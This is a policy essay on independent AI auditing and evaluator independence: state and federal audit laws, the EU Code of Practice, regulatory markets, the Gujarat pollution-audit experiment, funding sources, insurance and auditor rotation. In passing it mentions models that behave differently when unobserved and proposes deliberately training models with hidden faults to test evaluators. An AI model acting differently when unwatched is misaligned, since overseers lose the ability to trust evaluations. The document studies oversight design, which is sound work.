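From 2029, AB 1405 will forbid anyone to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The definition covers only audits of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so METR's tests of what a model can do would probably fall outside it. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry.

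According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law requires an auditor to turn down work if money, business dealings, a job or any other "interest or relationship" could reasonably be thought to compromise its objectivity. On an ordinary reading, this could include a close friendship, though the auditor has to recognise the problem first. The law also bans auditors from judging systems or processes they helped to design, which addresses the self-review threat.

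If METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic had been a covered audit, the law would have required the team member who discussed a role with Anthropic to leave the project before the talks began. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law dropped this ban, so an auditor can start job talks within days of signing a report. Someone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

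AB 1405 also addresses pressure from an examiner's own managers, a problem that Carmen Segarra's dispute with the New York Fed raised. An auditing firm may not punish an employee for telling the authorities that the firm has broken the law's rules, including the duty to exercise impartial judgement. This might protect an employee who reports that a manager softened a finding to please a client.

Two features weaken the law. The auditor only has to give its report to the audited company, so the public may never see it. Licensed accountants and their firms also count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which are much older and more detailed than any in AI but were not written with frontier developers in mind.

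### The EU asks for evaluation of the model

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (Appendix 3.5, quoted in Charnock et al.). These evaluators examine the model itself, while an Illinois auditor examines whether the company has followed its framework, so a developer could pass one examination and do badly in the other.

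The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code call it "a voluntary tool". A developer that doesn't sign must still meet its obligations under the AI Act, but can do so in another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

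The developer appoints the evaluator, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions to the duty to get an outside evaluation. Under one, a signatory is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. This makes sense for a minor update, but the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores could differ in how well they behave when nobody is watching.

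The other exception applies when a signatory can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Few organisations can do the work, so without this exception some signatories might be unable to comply. But it also means that the Code gives the public less protection where evaluators are scarcer. If a developer offered poor access or insisted on a right to block publication, every good evaluator might turn it down, and the developer might then rely on the exception. Whether that would work depends on how closely the EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, examines the terms the developer offered.

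### Where the IVO idea comes from

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea behind IVOs under the name "regulatory markets". Hadfield set it out for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. A regulatory market would work like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of disaster.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they have a way of achieving that outcome.
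3. Each AI developer must buy oversight from one of them.
4. The private regulators compete by finding better or cheaper methods.
5. The government checks their results and takes away the licence of any that fail.

Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than developers do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Private regulators could hire better experts and change their methods faster. Competition should improve those methods, as long as the government can stop regulators from competing to be lenient. That is hard to do while developers choose their own regulator.

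According to the Institute for Law & AI, the AI policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version of the idea called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Connecticut now has a pilot that lets it approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification under the pilot would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it.

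Fathom also sponsored SB 813, which was much closer to Hadfield's idea in its original version than in its final one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions. In the original, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield". A later version replaced it with a state commission on AI standards, which the legislature also removed.

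California's enacted law keeps the second step and part of the fifth. By January 2028, a state agency must decide what qualifies an organisation as an IVO and how to suspend one that performs badly or has serious conflicts of interest. This creates suppliers for a regulatory market, but the state sets no level of safety for them to enforce, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts only as relevant evidence.

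This makes SB 813 safer in one respect. A certificate that carries a large legal advantage can be worth buying even if it provides no useful information, but California's designation carries little advantage. However, developers with something to hide can choose not to take part. An IVO must also have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which could exclude METR for the same reason as Anthropic's own definition of independence.

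### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield's original idea. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and it was still there in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

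The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two tiers of requirements for developers of models above the Illinois computing threshold. A company would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois if, over three years, it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need an IVO licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department.

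The IVO would have a much harder job than the auditor. It would decide whether the company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the model would pass. At 6%, the expected harm would be $60 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can establish which probability is right, so the verdict would depend heavily on whose arguments the IVO found convincing, a judgement that familiarity can seriously distort.

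The bill does more to address this danger than the state laws do. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the company it assesses. IVOs would also have to report their funding sources and check the ties of their own staff and leaders. These rules could expose the donors' stakes that Bak-Coleman complained about. If the official applied them strictly, they might also exclude many of the people who currently know how to evaluate frontier models. A federal watchdog would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent enough.

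An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, but would keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a reason to put bad news in writing. In the earlier access model, an evaluator whose client could replace it had b = 3, V = 10 and q = 0.4. It kept quiet because its expected loss from publishing was 4, which is more than b. Suppose its licence is worth 30, because it has several clients, and keeping quiet adds a chance r of losing the licence later. It will report the problem if 3 + 30r > 4, which requires r to be only a little over 3%. With one client and a licence worth 10, r would have to exceed 10%. The rule works less well for the rarest disasters, since r is small when a hidden danger is unlikely to come to light.

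Findings would also have greater consequences than in Illinois. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Other violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day each, whereas a first violation in Illinois could cost at most $1 million in total.

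In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own frontier audit requirements, and the summary names SB 315 among its targets. The trade could be good for safety if Congress passed the bill as written, but it would be a poor one if Congress weakened the federal audit and kept the ban on state audits. Illinois's law guards against part of this risk by letting developers follow a federal law instead only if that law requires equivalent or stricter audits, but a federal ban would override that safeguard.

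### Promises and proposals outside the law

Developers have also made promises that no statute enforces. In one, the Accord on Super Intelligence, they agreed with the White House to hire safety auditors by the end of 2026. A company that missed the deadline would risk only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. Neither of the September laws mentions embedded evaluators, but an expert group in California was due to report on them in November 2026.

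In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it too early to say what the tests should be. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing by a qualified third party, and wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, a slightly awkward choice because the agency left much of the 737 MAX's approval to Boeing.

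The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay is stricter than Illinois's law in some ways. An evaluator would go beyond checking compliance and judge whether the company's risk report was sound. The evaluator would also publish its own review, say whether the company's redactions were appropriate, and be free to criticise how the company had treated it. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, and exploring whether to license them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the framework at length.

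In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill by Anthropic under which evaluators would need no licence. The company had previously suggested only exploring licences, so this isn't quite a reversal. There is a reasonable case against licensing, since a slow or politicised licensing office could exclude good evaluators. But without licensing, an evaluator that hid a danger couldn't lose its licence, which is the main penalty in the FRONTIER Act, and developers could choose from more evaluators, including weak ones.

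### Supporters and opponents

Both governors who signed the state laws said the federal government had not kept up with events. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that California's Gavin Newsom cited concerns from "recent incidents" and called for national rules. JB Pritzker of Illinois said states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to.

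Supporters of the FRONTIER Act mostly praise its flexibility. Fathom likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government kept the power to revoke their licences. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law. These are good reasons to avoid fixing a test in a statute, though Fathom is not a neutral judge of the IVO model, having promoted it for years. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office adds that the spending thresholds spare smaller companies unnecessary bureaucracy.

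The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws. It argued that California was creating its own system of audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A company that operates in many jurisdictions could face several audits that cover similar questions in different ways. This is a fair concern about cost, and SB 813 partly addresses it by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits done for similar purposes. The concern is a weaker argument for waiting, because standards bodies can take years and companies that dislike audits have no reason to hurry them.

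The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813 because it said the seven members of the proposed state commission could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI, from healthcare to transport. The legislature then replaced the commission with an agency advised by working groups, so the opponents may have had some influence on the law even though they failed to stop it.

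### What developers' support says about capture

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law. OpenAI also supported the two California laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Readers of Stigler will suspect that companies that welcome their own regulation helped write it for their own benefit.

These laws fit poorly with the usual version of that suspicion, which is that large companies want rules that keep out smaller ones. Illinois exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its hardest requirements for companies that have spent at least $10 billion, so the burden falls mainly on the companies that support the rules. Those companies might still gain an advantage over a similarly sized rival that is less prepared for an audit, but a yearly audit is a small expense for anyone who can afford to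 train a frontier model.

Olney's advice to the railroads suggests a better reason for suspicion. A company may welcome supervision that satisfies the public but places little burden on the company. Under the Illinois law, the developer writes the framework, picks and pays the auditor, and redacts the report, and the maximum fine is tiny compared with its revenue. A company could support such a law because it believes in audits, expects them to be mild, or hopes to head off tougher rules, and its public endorsement would look the same in each case.

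Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the companies changed the rules for the worse, and the history of the drafts is mixed. SB 53 lost its yearly audit and AB 1405 lost its ban on joining the audited company, and both changes suited developers. But SB 813 lost its liability shield, the provision most valuable to them. It isn't clear from the drafts alone who asked for each change. Private comments to legislators would be much better evidence than public endorsements, especially if a company praised a bill in public while privately asking for weaker access or lower fines.

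The choice of which harms the laws cover may reflect a subtler influence. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, centred on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Anthropic's proposal covers similar risks. METR and many people at the frontier developers also worry most about these risks. Lawmakers may have adopted this list because the experts they met all shared it, which would be close to what Kwak calls cultural capture. They may also have adopted it because a disaster that kills thousands of people deserves its own law. California's legislature considered chatbots' effects on children in separate bills, some of which included audits, so lawmakers had not overlooked the subject.

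The companies' best opportunity to shape the rules is still to come. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the AI profession has barely begun to agree on any. In California, the working groups that advise on criteria for IVOs must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may consult consumer and labour groups, but it doesn't have to include them in the working groups. The companies' engineers know things that nobody else does, and the standards would be worse without them. But if the only other members are safety experts who used to work with them, the official standard could omit a problem they all overlook, and every auditor who followed it would miss that problem too.

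## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act and the European code, a developer chooses and usually pays its own examiner. Other industries have tried or considered giving these decisions to someone else. The best evidence on whether this works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certification for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

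Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the figures.

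Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
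- **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

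The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors didn't expect it. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Auditors also seem to have deliberately reported numbers just below the limit. Nearly three quarters of their particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

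Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. But about 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, and the new system made no clear difference to that.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group. About six months after the last audit visits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

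The dirtiest plants made almost all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This was probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was only slightly over. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected a serious penalty. In Illinois, where a damaging audit of an AI developer carries no automatic penalty, a more honest auditor might change developers' behaviour less.

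### Which change did the work

Each plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work, even with some re-checks. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. A fee below the cost of measuring would tempt even an assigned auditor to invent the readings.

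Some evidence hints at the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the new system was falling until the accuracy bonus began, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors had already worked under random assignment and central payment for a year, so the bonus probably made them more honest still. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could also explain the jump.

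People who want a public body to assign AI evaluators should be careful about citing the Gujarat experiment. It shows that assignment, outside payment and re-checks work well together, but not that assignment and outside payment would work without re-checks.

The experiment is also better evidence about dependence than about familiarity. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had hired it. These firms evidently knew how to report honestly, and did so more often when the plant could neither dismiss them nor withhold their fee. But someone who makes up a reading knows it is false, so the experiment doesn't show how assignment would affect an examiner who sincerely believes a friend's explanation, the kind of bias that Moore and colleagues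 worried about. Random assignment may also have sent some auditors to plants where they knew nobody, so part of the improvement could come from reduced familiarity.

### What someone could re-check in AI

A second team can check a measurement of a chimney's pollution by measuring it again ten days later. Some parts of an AI evaluation can be checked in a similar way, because a second evaluator can run the same tests on the same version of a model or try to get past the same monitoring system. But nobody can measure whether a company's precautions make a catastrophe sufficiently unlikely. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The two problems are connected because it is hard to catch a biased evaluator when nobody knows the right answer.

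Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose an examiner would gain g from a false report. The chance of a re-check is c, the chance that a re-check exposes the falsehood is d, and exposure would cost the examiner L. Honesty pays only if

c × d × L > g.

In Gujarat, the chance that a report was re-checked (c) was 0.2. If a re-check had a 0.9 chance of exposing a lie (d), the examiner would have to lose about 5.6 times as much from exposure as it gained by lying to deter it from lying. For a judgement about AI risk, d might be only 0.1, and the loss would then have to be 50 times the gain. Even re-checking every report would only reduce this to 10 times.

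A bonus for accuracy is also harder to design. A public body could reward AI evaluators whose conclusions matched those of a second evaluator, but if both had absorbed the same assumptions from developers, both could be wrong and still get the bonus. It would be better to reward evaluators for claims that someone can check later, such as a forecast of how the next model will perform.

In a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, the person who hires an examiner secretly changes something and sees whether the examiner reports it. A public body could also test AI evaluators this way, by having a developer train a model with a hidden fault, mixing it in with the others, and seeing whether the evaluator finds it. The evaluation would then have a known right answer, and it might expose excessive trust as well as dishonesty. The test would work only for faults that somebody had thought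 of planting, and the developer would have to keep the secret from evaluators its staff might know well.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms worked in the two regions, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. In AI only a handful of organisations can do the work, and each has its own speciality, so a random draw would often have few suitable candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments would suit frontier developers, but would also give evaluators more time to grow familiar with them.

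### The credit-rating board that never opened

Before 2008 the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed taking that choice away from the banks. HousingWire, a trade publication, reported at the time that an issuer would submit its product to a board under the SEC, and the board would pick an agency at random for the initial rating. The issuer would still have paid for the rating.

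The Senate passed Franken's amendment by 64 votes to 35, with support from both parties. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, at first required only a study. CEPR, a think tank that supported the amendment, blames this change on Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee responsible. After the study, the SEC had to introduce the assignment system unless it determined that an alternative would better serve the public interest and investors, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

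The law firm Orrick lists the three options the SEC considered in its December 2012 report: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule, and new ways of paying the agencies. The rule was meant to let agencies that the issuer hadn't hired see the same information as the hired agencies and publish their own ratings. The report recommended only a roundtable discussion of the options, which Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes as a call for more research before any decision. Franken was still pressing the SEC in May 2013, according to MPR News' *Franken wants board to monitor credit ratings firms* (2013), but the SEC never created the board.

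Politics is part of the reason. The law let the SEC postpone a decision, which gave the industry time to organise against the plan, as GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment* reported. By the end of 2012 the public was also less angry about the crisis, which fits Bernstein's account of how regulators lose their early zeal.

But if a board assigns agencies at random, a careless agency gets as much work as a careful one. MPR News describes a version in which the board would send more business to the most accurate agencies. That would fix the problem, but the board would need a way to measure accuracy. It can take years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and an agency can look accurate for a long time while house prices are rising. Parsont (2011), a lawyer sympathetic to the proposal, urged the SEC to adopt only a refined version of part of it.

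An AI board would face the same choice with worse information, because a model that hasn't caused a catastrophe may have been safe or just lucky. So assigning evaluators at random from those who meet a minimum standard seems more practical than rewarding the most accurate ones, at least until someone finds a good way to measure accuracy.

### Directors who choose the auditor

Congress made a smaller change for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse. The act has a listed company's audit committee choose the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The committee's members are directors who have no management job at the company and take no consulting fees from it. This arrangement gives the auditor some protection from a manager who wants to replace it, but the company still pays the auditor.

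A frontier developer could do something similar. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings, could also choose the company's evaluators. That would help if a product team wanted to drop a strict evaluator against the board's wishes, but much less if the whole company, including the board, wanted to release a model quickly.

Directors on an audit committee represent shareholders, who lose money when the accounts are false and so have a reason to want a strict auditor. Most victims of an AI catastrophe, however, would own no shares in the company. A committee that served its shareholders perfectly could still choose an evaluator that was too lenient to protect everyone else.

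### Accenture's contract and METR's donors

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

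Anthropic will fund the work directly. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It deserves some credit for this, since companies rarely point out conflicts of interest in their own arrangements. But its explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic and its rivals could set up a pooled fund without waiting for a law, although they would have to agree on who controlled it.

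Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of about $70 billion. Arthur Andersen's chief executive cited a very similar percentage in defending its work for Enron. The evaluators themselves may need the contract much more than Accenture does, because Faculty is a small part of Accenture and this would be one of Faculty's largest projects.

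The two companies also do other business together. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This gives Accenture some bargaining power, since Anthropic wouldn't want to lose such a customer. But Anthropic has also announced joint products with Accenture, including a service that helps companies adopt AI in their engineering teams. A report that drove customers away from Anthropic's models could therefore cost Accenture sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on other significant business between a developer and its embedded evaluator would rule out this arrangement.

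METR, which refuses developers' money, has no sales to lose, but it does need its donors to go on giving, and some of them have ties to developers. The source of an evaluator's money changes whom it has to please, and each source has its own problem:

| Source of money | Whom the evaluator has to please | Likely effect on its work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer it evaluates | That developer | Leniency towards the developer |
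| Donors | Foundations and wealthy individuals | More attention to the risks donors care about; perhaps leniency towards companies they have invested in |
| A voluntary pool | The contributing developers as a group | Leniency about weaknesses they all share |
| A compulsory levy on developers | The body that distributes the money | Depends on who runs that body |
| The state | Ministers, officials and legislators | Leniency when the government wants fast AI growth; possibly harshness towards companies it dislikes |
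| An insurer | The insurer | More attention to harms the insurer would have to pay for |

Pooled funding weakens any single developer's threat to stop paying. If four developers contribute equally and one leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses at most a quarter of its income from the pool. But all four might want a more lenient evaluator if they dislike the same finding, for example that none of them can reliably monitor its own AI agents.

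A compulsory levy solves this problem because no developer can opt out. In accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect auditors and funded it with a fee on listed companies, which can't withhold the fee even if they dislike an inspection. The sums needed are not large for the AI industry. A levy of 0.1% on companies with a combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's recent $71 million in commitments. The industry could still lobby to lower the levy or to put people friendly to it on the body that distributes the money.

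The evidence from Gujarat and from Short and colleagues' factory audits suggests that payment by the company under examination is the worst of these arrangements. There is little evidence for choosing among the others. A compulsory levy with random assignment comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, where the money came from a pool the researchers had raised. None of these funding sources would directly reduce familiarity.

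### Insurance in place of hired verifiers

To fix the conflict of interest, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring private verifiers. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay if it had underestimated the danger.

LawAI also argues that an insurer may care about harms its customer would ignore. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours as well as its owner, but the owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from the neighbours' safety too. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

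The main weakness of relying on insurers is that the possible losses can far exceed the coverage. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its developer has $10 billion of insurance. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to the public but only $50 million to the insurer, so the insurer wouldn't insist on one that cost more than $50 million. Insurance should therefore work better for common harms, such as faulty software that damages customers' businesses, than for the catastrophes that the audit laws are about.

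Insurers may also struggle to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check customers' security well enough to improve it. This criticism is mostly about companies that use AI. A law could give a frontier developer's insurer the right to inspect the company, which would help the insurer check its models and controls. But the insurer would then need experts and would probably hire them from METR or similar groups, so the problem of familiarity would return.

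Supporters of private verifiers reply that verifiers would do more than auditors. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compares their work to an independent crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises. That would be an improvement on the Illinois audit, but the comparison doesn't support letting developers hire their own verifiers. Car insurers fund the best-known private crash tester in the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and it usually buys its test cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't pick a friendlier tester. An AI evaluator can't buy an unreleased model from a dealer, so a similar scheme for AI would also need a legal right of access.

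### The case for letting developers choose

One serious reason to leave the choice with developers is that they know what is new about their models and can look for evaluators with the right skills. A random draw might send a biology specialist to examine a monitoring system. A public body could reduce this problem by keeping a separate list of evaluators for each kind of work. But it would still rely on developers for some of the information, and a developer that wanted a sympathetic evaluator could describe the work so that only one candidate fitted.

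Evaluators also need to start quickly. METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face incident, and a slow appointment process could have left them with no fresh evidence to examine. A public body could avoid this delay by assigning each developer an evaluator in advance, perhaps for two years, who could start work the day something went wrong.

Security is a stronger objection. An embedded evaluator may see technical secrets that rivals or foreign governments want to steal, and a company forced to admit people it distrusts may tell them as little as the law allows. It might also have good grounds for distrust, for example if a competitor owned shares in the evaluator. The developer could have a right to object to a particular evaluator on stated grounds. The public body would decide whether the objection was reasonable, since developers could otherwise use security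 as a pretext for rejecting critics.

The hardest objection to answer is that the industry might capture the body that assigns evaluators. When each developer chooses its own evaluator, a bad choice affects only that company. A captured public body could give every developer a lenient evaluator, and the public would trust the results more because a public body had made the choice. The companies would have much at stake in the body's decisions, and most voters would never have heard of it, which is the situation Stigler described. The body would also need members who understand frontier AI, and many of them would be former colleagues of the people they were supervising. Political interference is another risk, since some White House officials already distrust evaluators with links to effective altruism and might exclude them for that reason alone.

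Franken's plan would have partly addressed this by giving a majority of the board's seats to representatives of investors, who lose money when ratings are wrong. No comparable organised group represents the public on AI risk, although insurers and large business customers would have some of the same motives. Random selection also helps, because a board that can't decide who evaluates whom has fewer favours to give. The board would still decide who gets on the list, so it should publish its criteria and its reasons for rejecting applicants. Developers would then have to influence a published rule, which is harder than quietly hiring a friendlier evaluator.

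## Rotation and limits on changing jobs

Even if a public body chose every evaluator and paid it from a levy, the evaluator would still get to know the people it examines. Rotation deals with this by making examiners leave after a fixed term. Some rules apply to the individual. For example, the accountant in charge of an audit may have to hand over to a colleague at the same firm. Other rules require the company to hire a different firm.

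Rotation doesn't make up for letting a company choose and pay its examiner. Gujarat's old audit system limited auditors to three years with the same plant, and auditors still invented readings to please the plants that hired them.

### How accountants rotate

In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over after five years. The partner must then stay off that client's audit for another five years (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*). The same limits apply to a second partner who reviews the lead partner's work. The accounting profession introduced a seven-year limit for lead partners in 1978, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shortened it to five after Enron's collapse.

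The audit firm can stay for decades. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, asked for comments on whether companies should have to change firms too. It received 684 letters, most of them opposed, according to Florio's *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (2024). In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid such a rule. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea without formally proposing a rule.

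The European Union went further and, since June 2016, has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. According to FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014), this limit can be extended to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Individual partners must hand over the audit within seven years. Italy began requiring changes of firm in 1975, so much of the evidence comes from there. An Italian company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine.

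### Why long relationships look good

Many studies of auditor rotation include no forced changes. Of the 80 studies on changing audit firms that Florio reviewed, 52 came from countries that had never required companies to change. Researchers often compared companies that had kept the same auditor for a long time with companies that had recently changed auditors.

*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared American companies that the authorities had cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with a matched set of uncited companies, and then with all other companies that had available data. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company. The paper found no evidence that it was more likely after a long relationship.

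Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) is the most cited paper in Florio's review. It looked at discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that reflects managers' accounting choices rather than normal business activity. Large discretionary accruals can be a sign of manipulation. *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* summarises the paper as finding that companies with longer auditor relationships had smaller discretionary accruals.

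These findings count against the idea that auditors get worse with time. But they are weak evidence of what would happen if a law ended long relationships, because companies don't change auditors at random. A company that wants to hide something may dismiss an auditor who objects, and the fraud then appears in the new auditor's first years even though the change didn't cause it. Auditors also drop clients they distrust, so the relationships that last tend to be with honest companies. And Carcello and Nagy could count only discovered frauds. If a very friendly auditor helped a fraud stay hidden, the company would appear in their data as honest.

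Gipper and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem among individual partners. About 38% of partner changes within American audit firms came before the five-year limit. Some had an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion. Unexplained changes were more likely after a company had corrected its published accounts or an official inspection had found fault with the audit. A bad audit can therefore lead to a change of partner, and anyone who compared old and new partners without knowing this could easily blame the change for the bad audit.

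AI evaluation would have the same problem. If developers with good safety practices kept their evaluators for years while careless ones often replaced theirs, long relationships would be associated with fewer incidents, even if every evaluator became less critical over time.

### What happened when the law forced a change

Italian companies had to change audit firms even if they were happy with the one they had. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, found that new firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less, then later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Departing firms didn't reduce their effort in their final year, but they charged 7% more than normal. Companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later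 years. Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence did not support forced rotation.

A second Italian paper reached a more favourable conclusion. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014) points out that an auditor could be reappointed after its first and second three-year terms but not after its third. Auditors were most conservative in the third term, insisting on stricter accounting. This suggests that they became tougher once they had nothing to gain from pleasing the client.

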